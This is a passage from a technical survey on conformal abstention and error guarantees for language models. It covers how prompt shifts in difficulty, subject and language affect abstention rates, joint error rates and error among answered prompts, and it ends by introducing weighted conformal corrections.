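The share of steps kept gave a much weaker warning when only difficulty changed. Between the easiest and the hardest arithmetic expressions, it fell only from about 99% to 94.7%, while the risk tripled. Counting empty outputs would have added little on arithmetic, since CROP produced none at the 5% target when it was calibrated on the same dataset. On GSM8K, it returned nothing for 6.4% of the solutions even without a shift, so a developer would need to know that baseline before treating empty outputs as a warning.

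## Abstaining from questions

Deleting every claim from a response amounts to abstaining. An abstaining system either gives a complete answer or returns a message such as "I don't know". The usual conformal guarantee for abstention limits the joint error rate, which is the share of all prompts that the system answers wrongly. It does not limit the share of given answers that are wrong, and a change in the prompts can widen the gap between the two rates.

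### Agreement between samples as confidence

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Its experiments used Gemini Pro, a 2023 Google model that is now several generations old.

1. The model writes a main answer, always choosing the most likely next token.
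2. It writes ten more answers with randomness switched on.
3. It judges how many of the ten match the main answer, given the question.
4. The system returns the main answer if the number of matches reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The third step includes the question because agreement depends on what the user asked. "April 1912" and "June 1912" agree if the user asked for the year, but not if the user asked for the month.

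The plain match count comes from ten separate comparisons, so it is a whole number from 0 to 10. The expected match count uses one query instead of ten. The query asks the model how many of the ten answers match, and the score is the average of the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the replies 8, 9 and 10, the score is 8.7. Fractional scores allow finer thresholds, but the provider has to reveal token probabilities.

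Neither score can detect an error that the model repeats consistently, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. Drawing more samples can make the problem worse. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. The wrong answer will be the majority answer in 75% of batches of 11 samples and in about 98% of batches of 101. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) concludes that extra samples make such an answer look more certain.

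### The loss and the threshold

The loss for a prompt is 1 if the system answers and the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the joint error rate. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the loss never rises, which is the condition that conformal risk control needs. The rule is the one that CROP applies to reasoning steps. Here it picks the lowest threshold for which

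(1 + number of calibration prompts answered wrongly) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the number of wrong answers plus one can't exceed 10.1, so the threshold must leave at most 9 wrong answers in calibration.

To see why this works, suppose the developer already knew the outcome for the new prompt and chose the lowest threshold with an average loss of at most α over all 101 prompts. Under exchangeability, the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the 101, so its expected loss is at most α. In practice the developer doesn't know the outcome, so the rule counts the new prompt as a wrong answer. This can raise the threshold but never lower it, and a higher threshold never adds errors. The joint error rate is therefore at most α on average over calibration draws and new prompts.

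With a 5% target, the number of calibration prompts, n, must be at least 19, because the rule requires 1/(n+1) to be no more than 0.05. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calibrated on only 10 or 15 prompts, the system abstained from every test question. A version without the extra 1 answered some questions, but on one dataset its joint error rate exceeded 5%, at 7.9% with 10 calibration prompts and 6.8% with 15.

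### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, which give a person's schedule for a day and ask when the person could have visited a certain place. A fifth of each dataset was used for testing. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets, 800 and 3,200 questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report the joint error rate and the abstention rate, but not the error rate among answered prompts. The last column gives this rate, calculated from their averages.

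| Dataset and target | Score | Joint error rate | Abstention rate | Error among answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | – |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
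| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |

The joint error rate met the target in every row. With a 10% target and the expected match count, TriviaQA had a lower joint error rate than Temporal Sequences (7.1% versus 8.2%), but its answers were wrong more than twice as often.

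Lowering the target on TriviaQA from 20% to 10% halved the joint error rate because the system declined most of the questions. Among the questions it answered, the share of wrong answers rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. That rise could be chance, since there were only 200 test questions, but there is no sign that the stricter threshold selected more reliable answers.

In the row where the system abstained from every question, it did so for a similar reason. With 800 calibration questions, the rule allows 79 wrong answers. Since the system never answered, even the strictest threshold, ten matches out of ten, must have left at least 80 wrong answers. This means that on at least one in ten of the trivia questions, the model gave a wrong answer and judged that all ten of its other samples agreed with it.

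A simpler score, the model's log-probability for its main answer, did better than agreement on TriviaQA at the 10% target. With this score, the system abstained from 54.4% of the questions, and 13.6% of its answers were wrong. The score did much worse on Temporal Sequences, where the answers are often longer. At the 5% target, the system abstained from 61.4% of the questions, and 9.8% of its answers were wrong.

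Mistakes in labeling answers as correct or incorrect make these rates less precise. A word-overlap rule labeled the trivia answers and made no mistakes on 100 that the researchers checked by hand. For Temporal Sequences, the model compared its own answers with the reference and made 4 mistakes in 100. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate on that dataset could be 5 percentage points higher than measured, a gap as large as the stricter target error rate.

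### How the two error rates move apart

If J is the joint error rate and A the abstention rate, the same arithmetic as for empty filtered responses gives

error among answered prompts = J / (1 − A).

If the joint error rate is 10%, then 12.5% of answers are wrong when the system abstains on 20% of prompts, and 25% are wrong when it abstains on 60%.

A shift in the prompts can make a system's answers less reliable without violating a guarantee on the joint error rate, which is the share of all prompts that receive a wrong answer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, a system answers 700 correctly and 100 wrongly and abstains from 200. Its users then move to a subject on which the model has less correct information but just as much false information. Out of 1,000 prompts, the system now answers 300 correctly and 100 wrongly and abstains from 600. The joint error rate is still 10%, but the share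 of answers that are wrong has doubled from 12.5% to 25%.

Confident errors don't change the abstention rate or the set size, so the joint error rate (the share of all prompts answered wrongly) can also rise unnoticed. The abstention rate only puts an upper limit on the joint error rate. A system that abstains from 60% of prompts can answer at most 40% of all prompts wrongly.

Controlling the error rate among answered prompts directly would be more useful, but it doesn't fit conformal risk control, because this rate can rise when the threshold does. If a system gives 500 correct and 100 wrong answers, and a higher threshold removes 200 of the correct ones, the rate rises from 17% to 25%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that, for this reason, a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv may fail to find a threshold that keeps this rate below a target. Such a threshold may also not exist. If a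 fifth of a model's most confident answers are wrong, a threshold on that confidence may never bring the error rate among answered prompts down to 10%, whereas a developer can always meet a joint target by abstaining more.

### Bounding the correctness of the answers given

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the joint rate is the wrong target because a developer can directly observe how often the system answers. In their method, the developer chooses this answer rate, which they call participation and write as 1−α, so α is the target abstention rate, not an error rate.

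Each calibration answer gets an uncertainty score, such as perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to its own words. The threshold is the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores, and the system answers a new prompt if its answer's score is no higher than the threshold. By the usual rank argument, the probability of answering is at least 1−α and less than 1−α + 1/(n+1). This part of the calibration doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

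A second bound concerns the answers that the system gives:

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1−β) / (1−α + 1/(n+1)) × c/n.

Here c is the number of calibration prompts that the model answers correctly, and 1−β is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. If k of the c correct calibration answers pass, 1−β equals k/(c+1).

For example, suppose n = 99 and the developer wants the model to answer half the prompts, so 50 calibration answers pass. If the model is correct on 60 of the 99 prompts and 45 of those correct answers pass, the bound is (45/61) / 0.51 × (60/99), or 87.7%. This is slightly below 90%, the share of passing answers that are correct (45 of 50).

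The derivation assumes exchangeable prompts, a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and uncertainty scores without ties. It also treats c/n, the accuracy on the calibration prompts, as the model's true accuracy. Exchangeability ensures only that the two agree on average over calibration draws. With 60 correct answers out of 99, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 5 percentage points, and the formula does not account for this sampling error. β comes from the same calibration sample, which adds to the uncertainty. The result is therefore closer to an estimate than to a strict finite-sample guarantee.

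The geometry in the title refers to a better uncertainty score. Xu and colleagues follow the model's internal representation of the text from layer to layer and measure how much the blocks thought to store factual knowledge contribute to it, how far they rotate it, and how closely it lines up with the typical directions for correct and incorrect answers. A trained classifier combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

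They tested the method on six datasets (Natural Questions, TruthfulQA, SimpleQuestions, SciQ, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA), using small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On average, 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the highest average among the scores they compared. They report correctness at answer rates from 10% to 90% but omit the joint error rate, which is the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer. A developer can calculate it by multiplying the answer rate by the share of answers that are wrong. If 25% of answers are wrong, the joint error rate is 2.5% when the system answers 10% of prompts and 22.5% when it answers 90%.

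AUROC measures how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets a better score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Gemma-3-4B, the new score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 on GSM8K to 0.86 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.53 and 0.60 for perplexity.

These results provide little evidence about prompt shift. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to build the score and split the rest at random between calibration and testing. The representations they call "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" come from correctly and incorrectly answered questions in the same dataset. A new domain could invalidate the learned score as well as the threshold.

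If a shift in subject or difficulty changed the distribution of uncertainty scores, the answer rate would probably leave its target range, and the developer could see this without labels. If the shift lowered accuracy but left that distribution unchanged, the answer rate would stay on target. The correctness bound in the example would still be 87.7%, because the developer calculated it from the old prompts.

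### Questions that have no valid answer

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or because the question has no right answer, as with "Why does the Moon produce its own light?" If the calibration prompts all have valid answers, unanswerable questions in deployment are a distribution shift.

Suppose a system has a joint error rate of 10% and an abstention rate of 20%, and then a fifth of its prompts become unanswerable. If it answers half of those, its joint error rate rises to 18% and its abstention rate to 26%, so 24% of its answers are wrong.

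Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one confidence score can handle both kinds of question. He gave five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark. For each model, he trained simple classifiers on the model's confidence in its answer and on its internal state just before it started to answer.

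Classifiers using answer confidence separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, but reached only 0.54 to 0.67 when separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Classifiers using the model's internal state separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. However, a classifier based only on which words a question contained reached 0.87. Much of the apparent signal therefore came from differences in vocabulary between answerable and unanswerable questions.

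CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, gives a fairer test because its questions with false assumptions come from the same forum as its sound ones. About a quarter of its questions rest on a false assumption, and Wagner used 500 of each kind. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the internal-state classifiers to between 0.69 and 0.73. Answer confidence was nearly useless, at 0.50 to 0.58, because the models answered questions with false assumptions as fluently as sound ones.

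Asking the models to look for false premises did not solve the problem. Given this instruction, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the internal-state classifier found suspicious, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones.

### Separate limits for the two kinds of error

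Wagner therefore sets two thresholds, one on answerability and one on answer confidence, and the system answers only if both scores pass. His risk limits for SelfAware allow the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong. He chooses the thresholds on one batch of questions and checks them on a second, using upper confidence bounds that both hold with 90% probability. For example, if the system answers none of 41 unanswerable questions, the upper bound on the share it would answer is 7%.

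With Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on confidence alone met both limits but kept only 31% of the model's correct answers. The two thresholds together kept 75%, and a single score combining both signals kept 81%. These percentages come from just 16 correct answers.

With Qwen2.5-14B, the confidence threshold alone did not meet the limit for unanswerable questions. Combining it with the answerability threshold met both limits and kept 47% of the correct answers. Wagner writes in his abstract that only the combination passed for this model, but his detailed results show that the answerability threshold also passed on its own, keeping 35% of the correct answers.

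No limit below 50% on wrong answers could be certified for any model. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, and each checking batch contained at most 23 questions the model got wrong.

Wagner doesn't report the joint error rate, the error among answered prompts or the overall abstention rate, because he calculates each risk within one type of question. For Llama-3.1-8B, they can be roughly reconstructed from the counts in his checking and test batches. Out of about 75 questions, the system seems to have given 12 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, which means a joint error rate of 4%, an error among answered prompts of 20% and an abstention rate of 80%. A perfect system would have abstained from 59 of the 75 questions, or 79%, so a high abstention rate isn't by itself a fault.

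For CREPE, Wagner could limit only the share of false-premise questions that the system answers, since the answers are too long to mark automatically. Four of the five models met a 15% limit. On the test questions, these four answered 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions and only 9% to 25% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-3B answered about 9% of each, so it stayed within the limit there by declining nearly all of them.

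Wagner also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of each dataset. For CREPE, between 45 and 55 of the splits produced a certified threshold, and at most 4% of those exceeded the limit on test questions. For SelfAware, the number of splits that produced one ranged from 18 for the smallest model to 68 for Llama-3.1-8B, and violations were similarly rare. Random splits test the procedure only on questions from the same source.

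Wagner also tested the answerability classifiers trained on SelfAware on CREPE, where their AUROCs fell from 0.97 or more on SelfAware to between 0.65 and 0.70. Classifiers trained on CREPE itself did only slightly better, so most of the drop is due to the harder task rather than the transfer.

He did not test whether a threshold carried over to the new dataset, however, and AUROC can't replace that test because it depends only on how the scores rank the questions. If every score fell by the same amount on the new dataset, the AUROC would be unchanged, but a fixed threshold might reject every question.

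### Harder questions and new domains

Work on abstention under domain shift predates conformal abstention for language models. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang studied selective question answering, in which a system may decline questions and the test questions may come from outside its domain. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite this work, but their experiments do not include such a shift. Like Xu and colleagues and Wagner, they set each threshold on the same dataset they tested it on.

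The joint error rate is the probability that the system answers and is wrong, so the general bound on coverage loss applies to it too. After a shift, it is on average at most α plus the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of confidence and correctness. Dividing this bound by the new answer rate gives a limit on the error rate among answered prompts, which becomes weaker as the system abstains more.

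Harder questions can change all three rates. In an invented example, a developer calibrates on an equal mix of easy and hard questions and keeps the threshold fixed.

| Questions | Abstention rate | Joint error rate | Error among answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix (calibration) | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Easy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hard | 50% | 16% | 32% |
| Very hard | 80% | 10% | 50% |

When all the questions are hard, the joint error rate exceeds its 10% target. When they are even harder, the rate returns to the target because the system answers so few of them, although half of its answers are wrong. An audit that measured only the joint error rate would therefore detect a problem with the hard questions but not with the very hard ones.

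In this example, the abstention rate rises with difficulty only because the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, which may not happen in a real shift. A transfer test therefore has to report the abstention rate and at least one of the two error rates. The other error rate can be calculated from these if the system answers at least one prompt.

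## When the prompts are in another language

The tests on new subjects also changed the difficulty of the questions, so they couldn't show how much of the loss came from the subject and how much from the difficulty. Changing the language allows a cleaner comparison, because translators can translate a question into many languages without changing its correct answer. In the largest test of this kind, a fixed threshold made three commercial models abstain more often in each of 50 other languages than in English, and the answers they still gave were mostly correct. On a second task, one of the models also abstained more outside English, but up to 29% of its remaining answers were wrong.

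### How language changes confidence

A language model can classify a request correctly in two languages but give the correct answer a lower probability in one of them. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model that picks one option from a fixed list. The request was "hey siri what's the time", and the list had 59 possible intents. The model gave the correct intent a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. It chose correctly each time, but a system that answers only when the probability is at least 0.9 would abstain in Swahili and Javanese.

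Lower confidence can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in English and in Swahili. In English it is 95% confident on 80 of them and 45% confident on the other 20, while in Swahili it is 85% confident on all 100. If its confidence always matches its accuracy, it would get 85 right in each language if it answered them all (76 + 9 in English). With a confidence threshold of 90%, it answers 80 questions in English and none in Swahili.

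Researchers often check a model's probabilities with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In this example the error is zero in both languages, so it would not show the difference in answer rates.

In other cases the probabilities themselves become less reliable. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, trained older multilingual models on English examples of a task and tested them in other languages. One task was XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One model, XLM-R, had an expected calibration error of 7.3 percentage points in English and 19.1 in Swahili. The error tended to be larger for languages with less training text or with grammar less like English. *Beyond the Final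 Layer* (2025) reports a similar gap for the newer LLaMA3, with an error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in other languages.

### A fixed gate in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues took 1,000 requests to a voice assistant from the MASSIVE dataset, each in 51 languages, and sent them to interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The interfaces return a probability for every option on a list that the developer supplies. If the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, the system acted on it. Otherwise it passed the request to a person, which counts here as abstaining. The question and the options stayed in English.

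This confidence gate is not conformal, because Yao and colleagues fixed its threshold at 0.9 in advance instead of calculating it from calibration data. It therefore has no guarantee, even before the prompts change. Like a conformal threshold, however, it stays the same when they do. Yao and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of requests answered automatically, which this report calls the answer rate.

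| Interface | Answer rate: English | Swahili | Javanese | Paired gap | Highest error among answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 11.2 points | 8.1% (Javanese) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 11.7 points | 7.0% (Albanian) |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 8.6 points | 8.2% (Albanian) |

The paired gap is how much more often the system answered requests in English than in another language, averaged over the 50 other languages. It includes only requests that the model classified correctly in both languages, so the gap comes entirely from confidence. On every interface, the system answered these requests more often in English than in any other language. For gpt-6-luna, the gap ranged from 2 points in Japanese to 37 in Javanese.

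Over all requests, accuracy explains part of the difference in answer rates. For example, gpt-6-luna was right on 78% of the English requests and 64% of the Javanese ones. But when Yao and colleagues reweighted the results as if 75% of the answers were correct in every language, the answer rate was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher in English than in the average language. This gap did not show up in gpt-6-luna's expected calibration error, which was between 2.2 and 5.7 points in all 51 languages and never differed detectably from the English value.

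Many of the extra abstentions withheld correct answers. The share of requests on which the model is right but the system abstains equals

accuracy − answer rate × (1 − error among answered prompts).

For gpt-6-luna, this share was 22% in English and 32% in Swahili. The same formula gives 39% in Javanese. The joint error rate was about 3% in English and 2% in Javanese, so a system with a 5% limit on that rate would have met it in both languages while giving Javanese speakers less than half as many answers as English speakers.

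The language of the instructions also matters. In a smaller exploratory test with 150 requests per language, Yao and colleagues translated the question and option descriptions into the language of each request. In Japanese, gpt-6-luna's accuracy stayed at 84%, but its answer rate fell from 56% to 27%. Across languages, its paired gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points. The other two interfaces showed no detectable change.

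The gap can be small. An older classifier trained on MASSIVE examples in all the languages had a paired gap of 1.8 points, but it made more mistakes, and its error rate reached 13.9% in Khmer.

MASSIVE's non-English versions are all translations from English, which might have favoured English. The English originals have also been public since 2022, so the models may have seen more of them in training. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a check with InjongoIntent, a dataset of requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages. Human translators put 622 of these requests into English.

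On requests that the model classified correctly in both versions, the system still answered the English one 25.0 to 33.4 points more often, depending on the interface. Overall, with gpt-6-luna, it answered 41% of the originals and 75% of the translations. These gaps are close to the 22 to 30 points for Swahili in MASSIVE, so translation from English probably did not cause the MASSIVE gap. The check covers one task, with only 31 to 40 human-translated requests per language.

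### Similar abstention, very different error rates

A developer could have regarded the extra abstentions on MASSIVE as wasteful but safe, but the exploratory data from gpt-6-luna show why this does not apply to other tasks. The data cover 150 MASSIVE requests and 300 XNLI sentence pairs per language, with the same gate at 0.9.

| Task and language | Answer rate | Wrong answers / answers given | Error among answered prompts |
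|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, English | 60% | 1 / 90 | 1% |
| MASSIVE, Urdu | 46% | 1 / 69 | 1% |
| XNLI, English | 68% | 23 / 205 | 11% |
| XNLI, Urdu | 47% | 40 / 140 | 29% |

In Urdu, the system answered almost the same share of prompts on MASSIVE and XNLI, but its answers were far less reliable on XNLI. Moving from English to Urdu lowered the answer rate on both tasks. The error rate among answered prompts stayed the same on MASSIVE but nearly tripled on XNLI. The result of one error in 69 answers comes from a small sample, but the study with 1,000 requests supports the low error rate, since no language exceeded 8.1% there with this model.

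On XNLI, the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely in Urdu than in English. It was right on 82% of the English pairs and 64% of the Urdu ones, and its expected calibration error rose from 9% to 19%. The model was less confident in Urdu, but it still gave many wrong answers a probability above 0.9.

The answer rate of laya-multilingual, a small open model, gave almost no warning of its higher error in some languages. On XNLI it answered between 71% and 83% of prompts in every language, but its error rate on those prompts ranged from 9% in English to 34% in the worst language.

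### Calibrating each language separately

When a developer calibrates one conformal threshold on many languages, the guarantee holds on average across that mix of languages, but not necessarily for each one. The usual fix is Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each language.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) tested this on news articles in 16 languages used in Africa, with seven possible topics and a 90% coverage target. The classifier is a simple statistical model that uses word and character counts, not a language model. The system assigned a topic when the answer set contained exactly one, and otherwise abstained.

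With a shared threshold, coverage was 90.2% overall but ranged from 77.5% in Somali to 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. The system abstained on 9.5% of the Somali articles, only slightly above the overall rate of 6.6%, even though about a fifth of its automatic Somali labels were wrong. Separate thresholds brought coverage in every language to between 89% and 91%, but required the system to abstain on 42.9% of the Somali articles.

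A second dataset, of tweets classified by sentiment, included two languages absent from both training and calibration. In one of them, Oromo, coverage under the shared threshold was 77.5%. The system abstained on 90.7% of the Oromo tweets, and its few automatic labels were right only 33.8% of the time, chance level for three classes. The high abstention rate was a strong warning sign, but the joint error rate was not, because it stayed at about 6%, below the 10% limit the method aims for.

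Vangala and Navya consider 100 to 200 labelled examples per language enough in practice. With 100, coverage varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 3 points. But calibrating in the right language does not protect against other shifts. When they calibrated on the tweet dataset's official development data and tested on its test data, coverage in Moroccan Arabic was 79.8%, even with its own threshold. Randomly re-splitting the same tweets restored coverage to 90%.

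Yao and colleagues applied this method to gpt-6-luna's outputs on the 150 exploratory MASSIVE requests, using half of them for calibration. The table reports averages over 200 random splits.

| Language | Shared threshold: coverage | Sets with one answer | Separate thresholds: coverage | Sets with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 53% | 91% | 56% |
| Swahili | 87% | 27% | 95% | 7% |
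| Javanese | 86% | 22% | 96% | 5% |
| Khmer | 84% | 30% | 94% | 8% |

With a shared threshold, coverage was below 90% in 16 of the 51 languages. Using a separate threshold for each language raised average coverage to at least 91% in every language but widened the gap in usefulness. The share of sets with a single answer was 30 points higher in English than in the lowest language under the shared threshold, and 51 points higher under separate thresholds. The average set contained 21.5 of the 59 intents in the worst language and 3.0 in English.

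Rounding caused part of this. The interface returns probabilities to two decimals, which leaves many options tied, and most of the separate thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. With a randomised cumulative score, English's lead grew only from 30 to 35 points.

Coverage is also a poor guide to how often single-answer sets are wrong. On XNLI, separate thresholds brought coverage to about 90% in every language, but 24% of the single-answer sets in Urdu contained a wrong answer.

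### Arabic and English medical exams

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, shows the same drawback with a small open language model and ordinary exam questions. The study used 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench, and set a separate threshold for each language. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability, as expected with random splits of the same exam.

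The set sizes are more informative. At a 90% coverage target, the sets from Qwen2.5-7B contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. They included every option for 25% of the English questions and 40% of the Arabic ones. In English, 23% of the sets had a single answer, compared with only 5% in Arabic. The larger Arabic sets reflect the model's lower accuracy, which was 56% in English and 43% in Arabic.

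Abstention also worked less well in Arabic than in English. When Qwen answered only the 20% of questions on which its top option led by the widest margin, 9.8% of its English answers and 35.4% of its Arabic answers were wrong.

These differences can't be attributed to language. The two exams are not translations of each other, and they differ in subjects, level of study and number of options, so language is confounded with difficulty. Mariya suggests testing both models on an English translation of the Arabic exam, which would remove this problem. The study also did not apply a threshold set in one language to the other.

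The second model, Jais-adapted-7B, shows that even the score can depend on the language. The prompts labelled the options with Latin letters, but on Arabic questions Jais often favoured the Arabic letter. The Latin letters alone accounted for 48% of its next-token probability. Including the Arabic letters raised this to 93% and changed the model's top choice on 35% of the questions, although accuracy hardly changed. A developer who compares thresholds across languages therefore has to check that the scores measure the same thing.

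### Thresholds for the error among answered prompts

Yao and colleagues also set thresholds to limit the error among answered prompts, choosing for each language the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of the answers to labelled tuning requests were wrong. On 500 other requests, gpt-6-luna answered 58% in English, compared with an average of 41% across languages. On the three interfaces, the answer rate in English was 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points above the average.

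These thresholds have no safety margin. For about half of the combinations of language and random split, more than 5% of the answers to new requests were wrong.

Learn-then-Test can add a margin. Yao and colleagues used it to certify thresholds that keep this error at or below 5% with at least 90% probability, again assuming independent draws from one source. They tested thresholds from 0.99 downwards until one failed. Even if the system makes no errors, it needs at least 45 answers to pass the first test, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.1.

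The table shows how often the procedure certified a threshold, across all languages and 200 random splits.

| Labelled requests per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

If no threshold passes certification, the system abstains on every request. With 500 labels, Perplexity Decider had a certified threshold in every split for English but in only 12% of splits for Khmer. When failed certifications are counted as full abstention, it answered 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% across languages.

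When Yao and colleagues started testing at a threshold of 1.00 instead of 0.99, they got no certified threshold for Microsoft's or Perplexity's interface. Neither interface returns a probability of exactly 1.00, so the first test had no answers to count and the procedure stopped.

### Translating prompts into English first

A developer can also leave the threshold alone and change the prompt. Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, translate the 50,000 non-English MASSIVE requests into English before the gate. The paired gap fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. With gpt-6-luna, the answer rate rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese, close to the 59% in English. The lowest answer rate after translation was 45%, in Khmer.

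The requests were originally English, so translating them back might simply have recovered the original wording. In 18.4% of cases, the translation matched the original exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Without those cases, the gap still fell by 7 to 11 points.

Translation made the system answer more often, but it did not make every language equally reliable. With gpt-6-luna, the error rate among answered Swahili prompts rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Together with the higher answer rate, this roughly doubled the joint error rate, from about 2% to 4%. A possible reason is that a mistranslated request can still be clear, fluent English, which gives the classifier no sign of the mistake.

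When each language had its own threshold, set for a 5% error rate among answered prompts, the answer rate for English was 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points above that of the average language before translation and 6.7 to 13.7 points above it afterward. For gpt-6-luna, translation did not detectably raise the average answer rate at this error target.

### No test of a conformal threshold from English alone

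The most direct test would be to calibrate a conformal threshold on English prompts and measure its coverage in other languages. A search of research papers found no such test for a language model. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which studies the effect of rewording a question, leaves multilingual settings to future work. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) compares ways to abstain in high- and low-resource languages, but without a conformal guarantee.

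Yao and colleagues also ran the closest experiment. They fitted a threshold for a 5% error rate among answered prompts in English and applied it to every language. This threshold is not conformal either. On MASSIVE, the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian. On XNLI, it exceeded 5% in all 15 languages, including English, where 9% of the answers were wrong.

The Russian results on XNLI show a risk of relying on abstention. With the English threshold, the system answered 44% of the Russian pairs and 45% of the English ones, but 22% of its Russian answers were wrong. The Russian and English error rates each come from only about 65 answers, though the difference between them is large.

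In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023), a conformal threshold for translation quality estimates that was shared across language pairs left some pairs below the 90% coverage target, though all stayed above 75%. For gpt-6-luna on MASSIVE, a single threshold for all languages gave 87% coverage in Swahili and 84% in Khmer. English's own threshold was usually stricter than this shared one, since it gave English lower coverage and more single-answer sets. Using the English threshold for Swahili and Khmer would therefore probably have reduced their coverage further.

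More encouragingly, Ahuja and colleagues rescaled XLM-R's probabilities with a single number fitted on English data, and its average calibration error on XNLI in other languages fell from 13.3 to 6.7 points. Fitting the number separately in each language lowered the error only a little further, to 5.4. However, they did not measure coverage, so it remains unknown whether rescaling would make a conformal threshold set on English data safer to use in other languages.

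## Corrections that use unlabelled deployment prompts

Separate thresholds for each language restored coverage, but they required correct answers in every language. After a shift, a developer often has the new prompts but no answers to them. The developer can still give more weight to the calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. The system can also refuse new prompts on which the model is unusually uncertain. Both corrections assume that the model is right about as often on a new prompt as on the calibration prompts that resemble it, and the developer can't test this without answers to the new prompts.

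### Giving similar calibration prompts more weight

Weighted conformal prediction, a 2019 method by Tibshirani and colleagues, corrects for covariate shift. It weights each calibration prompt by its density ratio, which is how common such prompts are in deployment divided by how common they are in calibration. If the ratios are exact and the relation between prompts and correct answers has not changed, coverage is again at least 1−α.

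Density ratios are very hard to estimate from raw text. The method also gives the new prompt a weight, which can be so large for an unfamiliar prompt that every option stays in the set. Lin and colleagues designed domain-shift-aware conformal prediction (DS-CP) to avoid both problems.

1. An embedding model turns each prompt, old or new, into a list of numbers (384 of them in the main experiments), so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
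2. A classifier learns to tell the calibration prompts from the deployment prompts.
3. If the classifier gives a calibration prompt a probability p of coming from deployment, its weight is p/(1−p), multiplied by the number of calibration prompts divided by the number of deployment prompts.
4. DS-CP adds one imaginary score of infinity. Its weight, the regulariser λ, is by default the largest weight of any calibration prompt.
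5. The threshold is the lowest score at which the scores up to and including it hold at least 1−α of the total weight, with λ included in the total.

The infinite score has the same role as the "+1" in the ordinary rank formula. If all the weights are equal, DS-CP gives the same threshold as standard conformal prediction.

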